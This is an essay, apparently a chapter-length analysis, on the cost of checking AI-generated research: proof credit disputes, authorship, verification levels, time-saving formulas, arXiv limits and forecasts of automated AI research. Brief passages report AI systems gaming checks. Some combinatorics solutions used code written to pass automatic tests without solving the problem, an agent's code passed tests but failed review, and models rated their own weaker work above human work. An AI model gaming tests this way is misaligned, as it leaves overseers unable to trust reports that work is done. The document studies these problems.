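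Fournier-Facio (2026), in *A torsion-free non-sofic group*, tried to identify what was new in the model's work. Experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved the model's key proposition, but they might never have thought to state it. Many similar statements are false or useless, and an AI has the time to try many of them. Fournier-Facio then used the proposition to build a different non-sofic group without the algebra that OpenAI had relied on, and posted the construction on the evening of the announcement. This suggested that the proposition was the main novelty, which is hard to tell from a Lean file.

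On August 3, OpenAI removed the claim about a decade without progress. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the results' correctness, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper that week. *Non-sofic Tarski monsters* (2026) cites a version dated August 6. Miller had found no contact address on OpenAI's paper, and wrote on August 16 that the company had still not replied.

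After the first version of Fournier-Facio's note appeared, readers pointed out missing citations, noticed a mathematical typo and simplified the last step of the proof. Fournier-Facio wrote that such feedback is possible only when a paper names its author and gives an email address.

Not every earlier author felt wronged. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) was "gratified" that an August proof by OpenAI's model started from Yuen's 2016 paper. That paper considered players who share quantum entanglement and play many copies of a game at once, and proved that their chance of winning every copy falls at least at a polynomial rate as the number of copies grows. The model proved that it falls exponentially. Yuen was disappointed, however, that the proof introduced its crucial step deep in the text without explaining it. Yuen thought checking the calculations might take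 an afternoon, but understanding why anyone would try this approach would take longer.

### When a model has read the literature

The unit distance disproof had raised the same problem in May. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Wood said that leaving out similar earlier results "would be professional malpractice" for a human who knew them. This standard is hard to apply to a model, which may have learned from a paper in training without being able to identify it as a source.

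An AI may reproduce published work it absorbed during training without crediting the source, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". For three Erdős problems whose solutions were already in the literature, they searched the record of Aletheia's reasoning and found no sign that it had copied the published answer. They could not rule out that it had absorbed the answer indirectly during training. Records of a model's reasoning can therefore reveal some copying but cannot prove originality. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* asks human authors to actively look for the sources of an AI's ideas, and to state in the paper when they cannot trace them satisfactorily.

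Even a careful search won't find unpublished work. In September 2026, questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research overshadowed OpenAI's announcement on the Navier–Stokes equations, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI said it had started the project after its researchers heard rumors that two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, had been solved. It then set its model to work on those that remained.

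### Who should sign an AI's proof?

In its August announcement, OpenAI said that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and real human intellectual work. Its staff accepted responsibility for the proofs' correctness but did not claim the ideas. This position on causal contribution is reasonable, since a byline usually shows who worked out the argument.

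Feng and colleagues believe that humans should write every mathematics paper, even when the AI's mathematics is entirely correct. An author has to answer for the explanations and citations as well as the proof, and they think only humans can do that. They rewrote Aletheia's solutions, correcting minor inaccuracies but keeping the core logic unchanged. They also told readers that the AI had found the solutions.

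These two views are largely compatible. OpenAI mainly addresses who found the proof, while Feng and colleagues mainly address who is responsible for the paper. People can sign a paper that plainly attributes its central argument to an AI.

The Leiden Declaration goes further and reserves credit as well as responsibility for humans, because AI relies on the collective work of many people. The mathematician Michael Harris, who writes Silicon Reckoner and was in the group that drafted the declaration, describes this as a political choice about authorship, not a logical deduction. He also quotes another of its authors, who thought it "very clever and extremely political" of OpenAI's staff to take all the responsibility and none of the credit.

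Harris points out that OpenAI would have to name human authors to publish in an ACM journal. But the ACM also requires every author to have made a substantial intellectual contribution. If an AI generated the whole argument, perhaps nobody qualifies. One of Harris's readers suggested listing the AI as a co-author while a human takes responsibility for its work. Another thought that whoever takes the credit for a paper should also take the blame.

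The blog Computational Complexity suggests treating a company like a large physics collaboration. The paper that confirmed the Higgs boson has "ATLAS Collaboration" as its author and lists nearly 3,000 people at the end. OpenAI could do the same and name someone for readers to contact. This would have helped Miller, but a long list of names can hide the few people who checked the proof. When the blog named the OpenAI researchers who had prompted the model and checked the unit distance proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the result was a company-wide achievement.

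A short description of who did what would be more informative than any byline. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) recommends describing the main components that AI helped to develop, without trying to attribute every step. A theorem might be mostly human work with one crucial lemma from an AI, or mostly AI work that depends on one human correction. Calling either theorem "AI-proved" or "human-proved" would leave out an essential contribution.

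### Naming and paying the checkers

Kallel and El Louadi want journals to create a named role for the person who certifies that a formal statement means what the original question meant. Journals would record who did this work, and institutions would pay for it where they could. Their best argument is that people who read a proof line by line often learn a technique they can use, while people who check a formal statement gain much less.

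They also propose labeling each result with one of four levels of assurance:

1. a kernel has checked the proof;
2. the authors have also separated the statements so that others can audit them;
3. a named expert has audited the statement;
4. someone has also published an argument that it matches the original question.

They put OpenAI's August results at level 2 and judged that the unit distance disproof had effectively reached level 4. The labels would show readers whose judgment they were relying on but don't cover the search for earlier work, so Miller's complaint could arise at any level.

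In *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026), the checkers received a more familiar reward, authorship. The authors had assembled a set of open problems, and OpenAI's internal models returned proposed solutions to 21 of them. The authors judged ten to be genuine. At least four of the 21 relied on cheating, such as code written to satisfy the automatic tests without solving the problem. Even the good solutions were poorly written and took a lot of work to understand.

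The paper divides the credit among those who chose the problems and ran the models, the company that trained the models, and the people who made sense of the solutions and explained them. It argues that mathematicians should give more weight to choosing problems and explaining solutions. Whoever works through an AI's solution would write it up, disclose the AI's role and present the result at conferences.

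This would give checkers publications, which matter for academic careers, but only when a solution turns out to be good. A mathematician who spends a month showing that a proposed solution fails would have nothing to publish. Paying checkers by the hour would reward that month the same as one spent confirming a good solution.

Credit also affects how honest people are about using AI. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) warns that researchers, especially those early in their careers, may hide an AI's help if they expect to get less credit after disclosing it. Giving real credit for checking and explaining would reduce that temptation.

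Good records would make it easier to assign credit. Eigner and colleagues propose a report that shows which decisions came from the human and which from the AI. In their small test, an ambiguous claim had two possible readings, and the software refuted one and proved the other. Whoever decided which reading the author meant would also decide whether the claim was true, which is a large contribution even though it might take only one sentence to make.

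### Grading three cases

The checkers' causal contribution was *decisive* if the reported results would have been mostly wrong or unusable without them. It was *substantial* if they changed the outcome a good deal but others could have replaced them, and *minor* if the outcome would have been nearly the same without them.

In mathematics, the checkers were decisive in the Aletheia project. They rejected nearly all of the answers they graded, including some that correctly proved the wrong statement, an error a Lean check would not have caught. Feng and colleagues believe the right expert could easily have solved any of these problems, which strengthens the experts' claim to credit under the Shapley value. But the checkers contributed little to the arguments, so Aletheia deserves most of the credit for the ideas in its five apparently new solutions. The human authors bear all the responsibility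 for the paper. They did not publish their hours, so nobody can calculate their share of the cost.

The volunteers who certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis played a minor part by comparison. Their work quickly gave people good reason to trust the proof, but dozens of others could have run the same programs. The people who had already written and reviewed Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis contributed more to the check than anyone who compiled the proof that day.

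In biology, experts contributed substantially to Co-Scientist's first round of leukemia drugs. Oncologists chose which of the system's suggestions to test, and without the laboratory experiments the project would have had only predictions. But many laboratories could have run similar tests on cells, and it is unclear how much the oncologists' choices improved the success rate, because nobody tested the drugs they left out. The experts might also have found some of these drugs without AI, which reduces the system's share of the credit. The people who wrote the paper are responsible for its claims about the drugs, including whether an effect on cells in a dish is likely to matter for patients.

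Outside chemists played a decisive part in the A-Lab case in materials science. They showed that the original claim of 41 new compounds was wrong, though they had not helped to make any of them. A Shapley calculation based on the number of announced discoveries would give them negative credit, because their work lowered the count. To credit them properly, the calculation has to subtract false claims or count only true ones.

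The A-Lab team also deserves some of the credit for checking, because it later refitted the data by hand. Its members wrote the paper, so they were responsible for correcting it. The outside chemists had no such duty, but they did much of the work of finding the errors.

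## Does AI still save time once the checking is counted?

AI saves experts time only if enough of its candidates are good. In a worked example with invented hours, counting only the candidate that succeeded makes a project look ten times faster. With the failures included, the project is 4.8 times faster at a yield of 31.5 percent and 1.2 times faster at 6.5 percent. Real savings are harder to measure. In a 2026 survey, scientists who saved time with AI estimated that they saved just under seven hours a week, but such estimates leave out the hours other people spend checking AI-assisted work.

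### Net speed-up and the break-even yield

Suppose an expert needs *T* hours to get one accepted result without AI, including the time lost on failed attempts. With AI, the expert spends *a* hours per accepted result on setting up the system and *c* hours on checking each candidate. At a yield of *p*, finding a good candidate takes 1/*p* checks on average, or *c*/*p* hours. The net speed-up is therefore

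*S* = *T* / (*a* + *c*/*p*)

In this example, *T* = 40, *a* = 2 and *c* = 2. The yields come from the Aletheia project, where 31.5 percent of answers were technically correct and 6.5 percent answered the intended question.

| Yield | Expert hours per accepted result | Net speed-up | Net speed-up if a check takes 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (counting only the success) | 4 | 10 | 13.3 |
| 31.5% | 8.3 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
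| 6.5% | 32.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 5.3% | 40 | 1 | 1.9 |

The last row gives the break-even yield, below which using AI takes longer than working without it. Setting *S* to 1 gives *p* = *c*/(*T* − *a*), which here is 2/38, or about 5.3 percent. Halving the time per check helps most when the yield is low, because checking then takes up nearly all of the expert's time.

The result depends heavily on *T*, which nobody can observe for a problem that AI has solved. AI may succeed mainly on problems that the right expert would find easy, as Feng and colleagues believed Aletheia had. If such an expert needed ten hours instead of 40, the speed-up would be only 1.2 at the higher yield, and at the lower yield AI would more than triple the time. But the right expert may be busy or may never hear of the problem. For the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved since 1859, *T* is so large that no plausible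 amount of checking would cancel the saving.

Two hours per check may also be optimistic. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) describes many AI solutions as cryptic, messy and needlessly complicated. Cohn hopes that working through one is easier than solving the problem from scratch, but calls it exceptionally unpleasant and slow. If a check took 20 hours, half as long as solving the problem, the break-even yield would rise to 53 percent. If it took more than 38 hours, AI could not save time even if every candidate were correct.

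### Errors that get past the checkers

Checkers sometimes accept a wrong result, and someone later has to find the error and deal with the consequences. This happens more often when good candidates are rare, even if the checkers are just as careful.

Suppose checkers accept every valid candidate and 2 percent of the invalid ones. If 315 of 1,000 candidates are valid, the checkers also accept about 14 invalid ones, so 4 percent of the results they accept are wrong. If only 65 are valid, they accept about 19 invalid ones, and 22 percent of the accepted results are wrong.

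If each of these errors takes 40 hours to find and fix, the net speed-up per correct result falls from 4.8 to 3.9 with 315 valid candidates. With 65 valid candidates, it falls from 1.2 to 0.9, so the project would have been faster without AI. But human results contain errors too. If 6 percent of them were wrong and took as long to find and fix, a correct result without AI would take about 45 hours, and the project with 65 valid candidates would take about as long with AI as without it.

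Forty hours might be about right for an error in a lemma that one other paper relies on, but an error about a drug could do far more damage if nobody noticed it until a clinical trial.

### What a cheap first filter changes

A project can also save time by rejecting some bad candidates before an expert sees them. On First Proof problems, OSVerify rejected 58 percent of invalid candidates and 5 percent of valid ones. If a filter did as well in the worked example, at a starting yield of 6.5 percent, experts would read about 7.4 candidates for each good one instead of 15.4. The net speed-up would double from 1.2 to 2.4, and the break-even yield would drop from 5.3 to 2.4 percent. The project would have to generate about 5 percent more candidates to replace the valid ones the filter rejected, but that would take computing rather than expert time.

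A person could do the filtering instead. If someone could reject candidates just as accurately after reading each one for ten minutes, this would add 2.7 hours per good result, and the speed-up would still be about 2.1. Real projects may gain less from a new filter, because many already have one, as Aletheia did, and the bad candidates that get past it are presumably harder to spot.

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that every model call and simulation used for filtering takes money and energy. It recommends choosing what to run based on how plausible a candidate is, what the test would cost and how much the result would reduce uncertainty.

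In biology and materials science, a laboratory also has to test candidates, whether a person or an AI proposed them. Suppose a biologist spends 20 hours drawing up a list of drugs, each test takes 20 hours, and one drug in ten works. Each success then takes 220 hours. If AI cuts the time for the list to two hours but one drug in ten still works, a success takes 202 hours, a speed-up of less than 1.1. If AI also doubles the share of drugs that work, a success takes 102 hours, a speed-up of 2.2. In this example, choosing better candidates saves far more time than producing the list faster.

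### The limit on a whole project

Let *v* be the unaccelerated share of a project, the part that AI does not speed up, and suppose that AI makes everything else *s* times faster. A project that used to take 100 hours still needs 100*v* hours for the unaccelerated work, plus 100(1 − *v*)/*s* hours for the rest. The speed-up of the whole project is

1 / (*v* + (1 − *v*)/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With *v* = 0.2 and *s* = 10, the project takes 20 + 8 = 28 hours instead of 100, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did the other 80 hours of work instantly, 20 hours would remain, so the speed-up can't exceed 5.

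If all of those 20 hours are checking, halving them would cut the project to 18 hours, a speed-up of 5.6, and raise the limit from 5 to 10. Doubling the speed of everything else would cut the project only to 24 hours, a speed-up of 4.2. A laboratory in this position should invest in better ways of checking before paying for a faster model.

The formula assumes that the unaccelerated work stays the same size, but AI can make it grow. If people have to check twice as much because more candidates fail, the 20 hours become 40 and the speed-up drops to 2.1.

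Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyzes 207,000 research sessions and includes scenarios for how much AI could speed up research. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, scientists who made full use of AI could hand over 27 to 52 percent of the hours in a new project, with a median of 38 percent. If those hours disappeared, the median project would be about 1.6 times faster (1/0.62). The same calculation for 52 percent gives about 2.1, close to the Anthropic study's estimate that output in statistics and computer science could roughly double.

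If researchers spent a quarter of the freed hours checking AI's work, the median time saving would fall from 38 to 28.5 percent and the speed-up from 1.6 to 1.4 times.

### What scientists report

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain how AI had changed their work. The best-known result, an average saving of nearly seven hours a week, covers only scientists who reported net savings, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). It therefore leaves out anyone who saved nothing or lost time.

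Someone who does 40 hours of work in 33 is about 1.2 times as fast. That gain is useful but far smaller than the speed-ups people report for single tasks, as one would expect from Amdahl's law.

Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 89 percent of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a tenth of that time checking its outputs, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter. They reported net savings, so they had presumably already subtracted the checking time. If they had not, a scientist who spent a quarter of the seven hours on checking would save a little over five hours.

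About 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41 percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. About a quarter said their backlog had shrunk.

A longer list of hypotheses is valuable if it contains better ones and the laboratory can pick them out. Otherwise, people just have more to sort through. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) asked Mihai Codreanu which was happening. He suspected that most of the waiting hypotheses were worth considering, but the study had not examined their quality. Nearly half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work. If so, some of the time saved produced less important results.

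These answers are weak evidence of how much time AI saves. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and nobody timed their work. METR's trial of software developers showed that people can even be wrong about whether AI saves them any time.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study for OpenAI, analyzed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking the model to clarify, check or revise its output. Within the same kind of task, they did this more often when the request called for more scientific expertise, so the people who are hardest to replace probably do the most checking. These usage records don't depend on the scientists' memory, but they can't show how long a scientist spent reading an answer or whether they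 then tested it in a laboratory.

### When other people do the checking

A project's net speed-up counts only the hours of its own experts, so authors can raise it by leaving the checking to others. In the worked example, an author who posted every candidate unread would spend two hours per good paper and appear to work 20 times as fast. At a yield of 6.5 percent, a reader would need about 31 hours to find each good paper. Three readers working separately would need a total of 92 hours, more than twice the 40 hours the author would have needed without AI.

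According to Ma, scientists can filter out bad work only if the time needed to check each paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within the hours they have.

arXiv, the site where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, came up against this limit in 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The latest month's papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions. If the site's volunteer moderators spent ten minutes on each paper, their monthly workload would have grown from about 3,400 hours to 6,700.

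On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which Boboris calls a "stopgap" while the site improves its tools. 量子位 (2026), a Chinese technology news outlet, explains that rejected papers count towards the limit because moderators still spend time on them. The net speed-up formula likewise counts *c* hours of checking for every candidate, good or bad. arXiv's limit gives authors a reason to weed out weak papers themselves. It also discourages them from slicing one study into several "salami" papers.

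The cap ignores quality, though, so it delays someone with three good papers but not someone with two bad ones. Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have, not on how much science people are doing. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the cap by taking turns to submit, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. And arXiv's moderators do not referee papers, so readers still have to decide whether each one is correct.

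### Tao's backlog of proofs

Tao expects similar backlogs throughout mathematics. *Mathematics in the age of AI* describes five stages in solving a problem: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI speeds up finding proofs, and Lean speeds up verifying them. The later stages depend on people, so Tao predicts that verified proofs will pile up waiting for a readable explanation, and that readable papers will overwhelm volunteer referees.

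In a backlog like this, saving authors time does not necessarily produce more results. Suppose mathematicians receive 100 AI-assisted papers a month and can referee 60. The queue grows by 40 a month and reaches 480 after a year. If a better AI raised submissions to 200 a month, the queue would grow faster, but the field would still accept at most 60 papers a month, even if AI saved each author weeks of work.

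Tao suggests that journals could use AI to flag papers with inadequate verification, missing credit or incoherent explanations, much as they already screen for plagiarism. This would give referees more time for the rest of the review, but Tao does not think journals can do without them. AI's polished writing may even make their job harder, because it can lack the signs that human authors tend to leave where they struggled. An unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, for example, shows a reader where to slow down.

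AI companies have little reason to do the later work themselves. Faisal (2026) reports in *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'* that Tao, on a podcast in November 2026, compared the proofs the companies' models produce to a "pile of toxic waste" that gets only "some minimal cleanup". In a September post, Tao (2026) wrote that the companies' silence about failures makes it harder to tell which problems are still beyond AI. Tao also warned that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now set off a rush of AI effort before the original project has reached its potential, which may lead mathematicians to stop sharing promising ideas.

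Tao proposes building separate places for machine-made mathematics, such as libraries of rough AI proofs that people later improve (The Decoder, *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*). That would reduce the load on journals, but someone would still have to improve the proofs.

Cohn argues that the purpose of academic mathematics is understanding, and that an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all". On that view, the net speed-up should include the time it takes to understand a result. Suppose understanding a human proof takes 10 hours and understanding an AI proof takes 30. In the worked example, at a yield of 31.5 percent, the human route then takes 50 hours and the AI route about 38, so the net speed-up falls from 4.8 to 1.3.

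Someone who only wants to run a faster algorithm could skip the 30 hours, although Cohn argues that usefulness and understanding can't be separated for long. Cohn points out that mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, even if they understand it better than the discoverer did, so they have little reason to spend those hours on an AI's proof. Cohn expects these norms to change, perhaps quickly.

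## What does checking imply for forecasts of automated research?

Forecasts of automated research depend less on how much checking people do today than on whether that work shrinks as AI improves. Measurements of how quickly a company produces better models already reflect the hours its staff spend on review, but staff estimates of how much faster they work may not. In a worked example with invented figures, if the share of work that AI doesn't speed up stays fixed instead of halving every year, a nearby milestone arrives about five months later and a distant one more than three years later.

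### From a faster pace to a date

Forecasters usually pick a milestone, estimate how much progress separates it from today's AI, and divide by the current pace. Suppose a milestone would take three years at the pace before AI helped with research. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, the milestone arrives in 21 months, and at 1.3 times it arrives in 28. In many models, this speedup grows over time because better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, so the milestone arrives even sooner.

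Forecasters can measure the speed of researchers or the speed of progress, and the two differ a lot. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from an estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as they used to. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms alone account for the acceleration, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall rate of improvement.

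Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model that weights them equally, so progress rises with the square root of labor, and tripling progress takes nine times as much labor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the initial increase in labor at four to nine times. The figure today would be higher, perhaps ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. A lab whose researchers work ten times as fast may therefore be making only twice as much progress.

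### Which way uncounted checking moves the date

If researchers report how fast they finish tasks but leave out the time they spend checking, forecasters will overestimate the speedup from AI and predict automated research too early. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2. METR had expected speed to overstate value. One possible reason for the gap is the time spent checking, and another is that people use AI for extra tasks that matter less.

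The gap can move a forecast date by months. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe their favorite way to forecast when AI will take over coding. They estimate the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, subtract 1 to get the extra speed, and calculate how long the extra speed takes to double. They then extend the trend to the level at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

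A speed-up of 3 adds 2 to the normal speed of 1. If the real speed-up is 2, the added speed is 1, which is one doubling behind. If the real speed-up is 1.4, the added speed is 0.4, which is about 2.3 doublings behind. If the added speed doubles every six months, a figure invented for illustration, correcting the speed-up would make the forecast date 6 to 14 months later.

Automatic tests can also leave out things that reviewers check. METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a few of the software tasks from its developer trial. The agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review. Models have improved greatly since then, but the kind of task still matters. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI can handle software tasks about 20 times longer when the results are easy and cheap to verify than it can on METR's standard set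 of tasks, whereas the post's author had expected a gap of about four times. A forecast based on the easily verified tasks would give a much earlier date for automated research, but it would be right only if the rest of research came to resemble those tasks.

Some errors can instead make forecasts too late. METR probably underestimated the benefit of AI in its more recent developer trial because developers held back tasks they did not want to do without it. A forecaster who extends today's pace will also predict too late a date if human review is slowing progress and machines are about to take over that review.

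### The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast

The most influential recent estimate of the multiplier comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

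METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this guess properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, changed its forecasts five days later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

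The forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By their definition, this is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

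The first definition accounts for human review. A company could not sensibly fire all its researchers if it still needed them to catch the AI's mistakes, so the AI has to check its own work at least well enough to beat the human team. The methods for estimating the date account for review less consistently.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher | How human review enters |
|---|---|---|
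| Extending the recent pace of progress in research judgment | July or September 2027 | Through its effect on the recent pace |
| Extending staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 | Only if staff subtract it |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 | Only if review counts as a task |
| Extending the gain in speed for each point of model capability | July or December 2027 | Depends partly on staff's own estimates |
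| The group's full model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | Through its effect on the recent pace |

The dates in the table are close together, but the methods share much of their evidence. Most depend on METR's report or on Anthropic's own figures, so an error in those would move several dates. Lifland and colleagues warn that staff's own estimates may be too high. The February date also moves later if the full model must match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

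METR's estimate of the pace has a major advantage over a survey because it reflects the time researchers spend checking, even though it doesn't measure those hours separately. If Anthropic's researchers spent half of October reading faulty code, the next model would arrive later and the index would rise more slowly. Failed experiments and time spent waiting for computers affect the estimate in the same way.

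The index also would not show whether Anthropic had sped up by skipping checks, unless the resulting mistakes lowered its benchmark scores. In addition, it measures progress on well-specified tasks, where people have the least checking to do. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence likewise comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to more complicated work.

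### Forecasters who give bottlenecks more weight

In *Updates from METR report*, an essay for the research organization Forethought, Davidson (2026) divides AI's improvement of itself into three stages. More capable models supply more research labor, that labor adds to total research effort, and that effort produces more capable models. Progress keeps accelerating only if the whole loop is strong enough.

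Davidson thinks METR's report is strong evidence for the first stage, because a fairly modest rise in capability seems to have produced a lot of extra labor, but only slight evidence for the second. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labor barely helps. But limited computing power could still cap progress at several times today's pace, and some algorithms may work only at scales that nobody can yet afford to test. Davidson agrees that full automation is closer than it seemed but is less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence.

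Davidson discusses computing, not human review, but a backlog like the one Tao expects in mathematics could limit the second stage in the same way. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. Companies have good reason to buy more experiment compute when AI makes their researchers more productive. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, Tadepalli calculates that doubling the growth rate of experiment compute would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI's contribution did not change.

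Tadepalli also doubts the staff's estimates of their speed-up, which came from informal Slack polls answered with emoji and reached 12-fold in October. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. By Tadepalli's calculation, this implies that researchers work about 1.3 times as fast and that overall progress is only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

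That comparison probably understates AI's total contribution, because the alternative was an older AI model rather than no AI. But answers to the question should still reflect the time spent checking, even if nobody asks about it, because researchers who spend half the day correcting an AI's work should be willing to give up less for it.

Work that AI doesn't speed up could explain part of the gap between the two surveys. If AI made 80 percent of a researcher's job 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go only 3.75 times faster. A researcher thinking about the faster part might honestly report a 12-fold speedup.

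The disagreement matters more for forecasts of what happens next than for the claim that AI is speeding up research. Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually argue that AI will lack data and feedback in other fields, and a faster pace at Anthropic does not show that they are wrong.

### Can AI judge research?

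Whether experts will have less checking to do depends largely on whether AI can take over their judgment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested one part of that judgment, the ability to choose good experiments. Its eight open-ended problems were typical of research at leading AI companies. The model under test designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while the same coding agent always did the programming, so better coding could not raise a model's score. Each run ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, an AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

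Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts to reach their scores (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), and cost about one-thirtieth as much as an average expert run.

This is strong evidence that AI can judge which experiment to run next when someone has already chosen the problem and a way to score the answer. It matters for forecasts because choosing better experiments has the same effect as having more computing power. However, Jaffe and Sherburn did part of the judging in advance. Their definition of research taste includes picking interesting problems, which the benchmark does not test.

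The rate of improvement depends heavily on the measure. The best models' advantage in computing saved has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which would multiply it by 16 in a year. Performance measured by final score has doubled every 14.6 months, with no recent change in the trend, which would multiply it by about 1.8 in a year. The difference may be because scores level off near the end of a run, so a slightly better score saves a lot of computing. A forecaster who used only the faster trend would get a much earlier date from the same experiments.

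Epoch AI found much weaker judgment when it tested models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), its staff graded the answers by hand against the standard they expect of employees. None of the six models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, even though they score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. The models tended to stick with their first attempt and struggled to identify the key findings.

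They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious problem for using AI to review AI, because such a reviewer would approve the weaker answer. It does not rule out automated review, since OSVerify reached better verdicts by having a model judge one objection at a time. But an AI's overall opinion of its own report is a poor substitute for an expert's.

Another test, of how well models judge untried ideas, produced a similar result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77 percent of the time, even after discussing their disagreements and dropping the pairs on which they lacked strong opinions. Such weak agreement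 among experts makes it hard to say what a perfect score would mean or to train a model to reach it.

Together, these tests suggest that AI will take over choosing experiments well before it takes over interpreting the results. Newer models could narrow this gap quickly, but forecasters should not use TasteVal's trend as a measure of research judgment in general.

### Is checking a temporary cost?

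People who expect checking to fade can point to how fast it has already changed. Over the three rounds of First Proof, public models went from two acceptable proofs out of ten to seven, so each accepted proof takes fewer checks. Programs checked the Riemann proof in minutes once it had compiled. AI research seems especially suited to this kind of progress, because many of its results are numbers. To test whether a change to an algorithm makes training cheaper, a company can train a small model with it and measure the cost and the score.

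Review is also less valuable when it rarely changes anything. If a lab's experts approve 99 of every 100 experiments that an AI proposes, it may be cheaper to run all 100, including the bad one, than to have experts review them. Companies under pressure to move quickly will probably notice this before outsiders do.

The argument for a lasting floor on checking time is that some checks don't speed up when the reader does. Cells take days to grow, and a small training run may not show how an algorithm behaves at a much larger scale. Goals can also be unclear. When a model scores better, someone has to decide whether it is more useful or only better at the test, and there may be no quick way to measure this.

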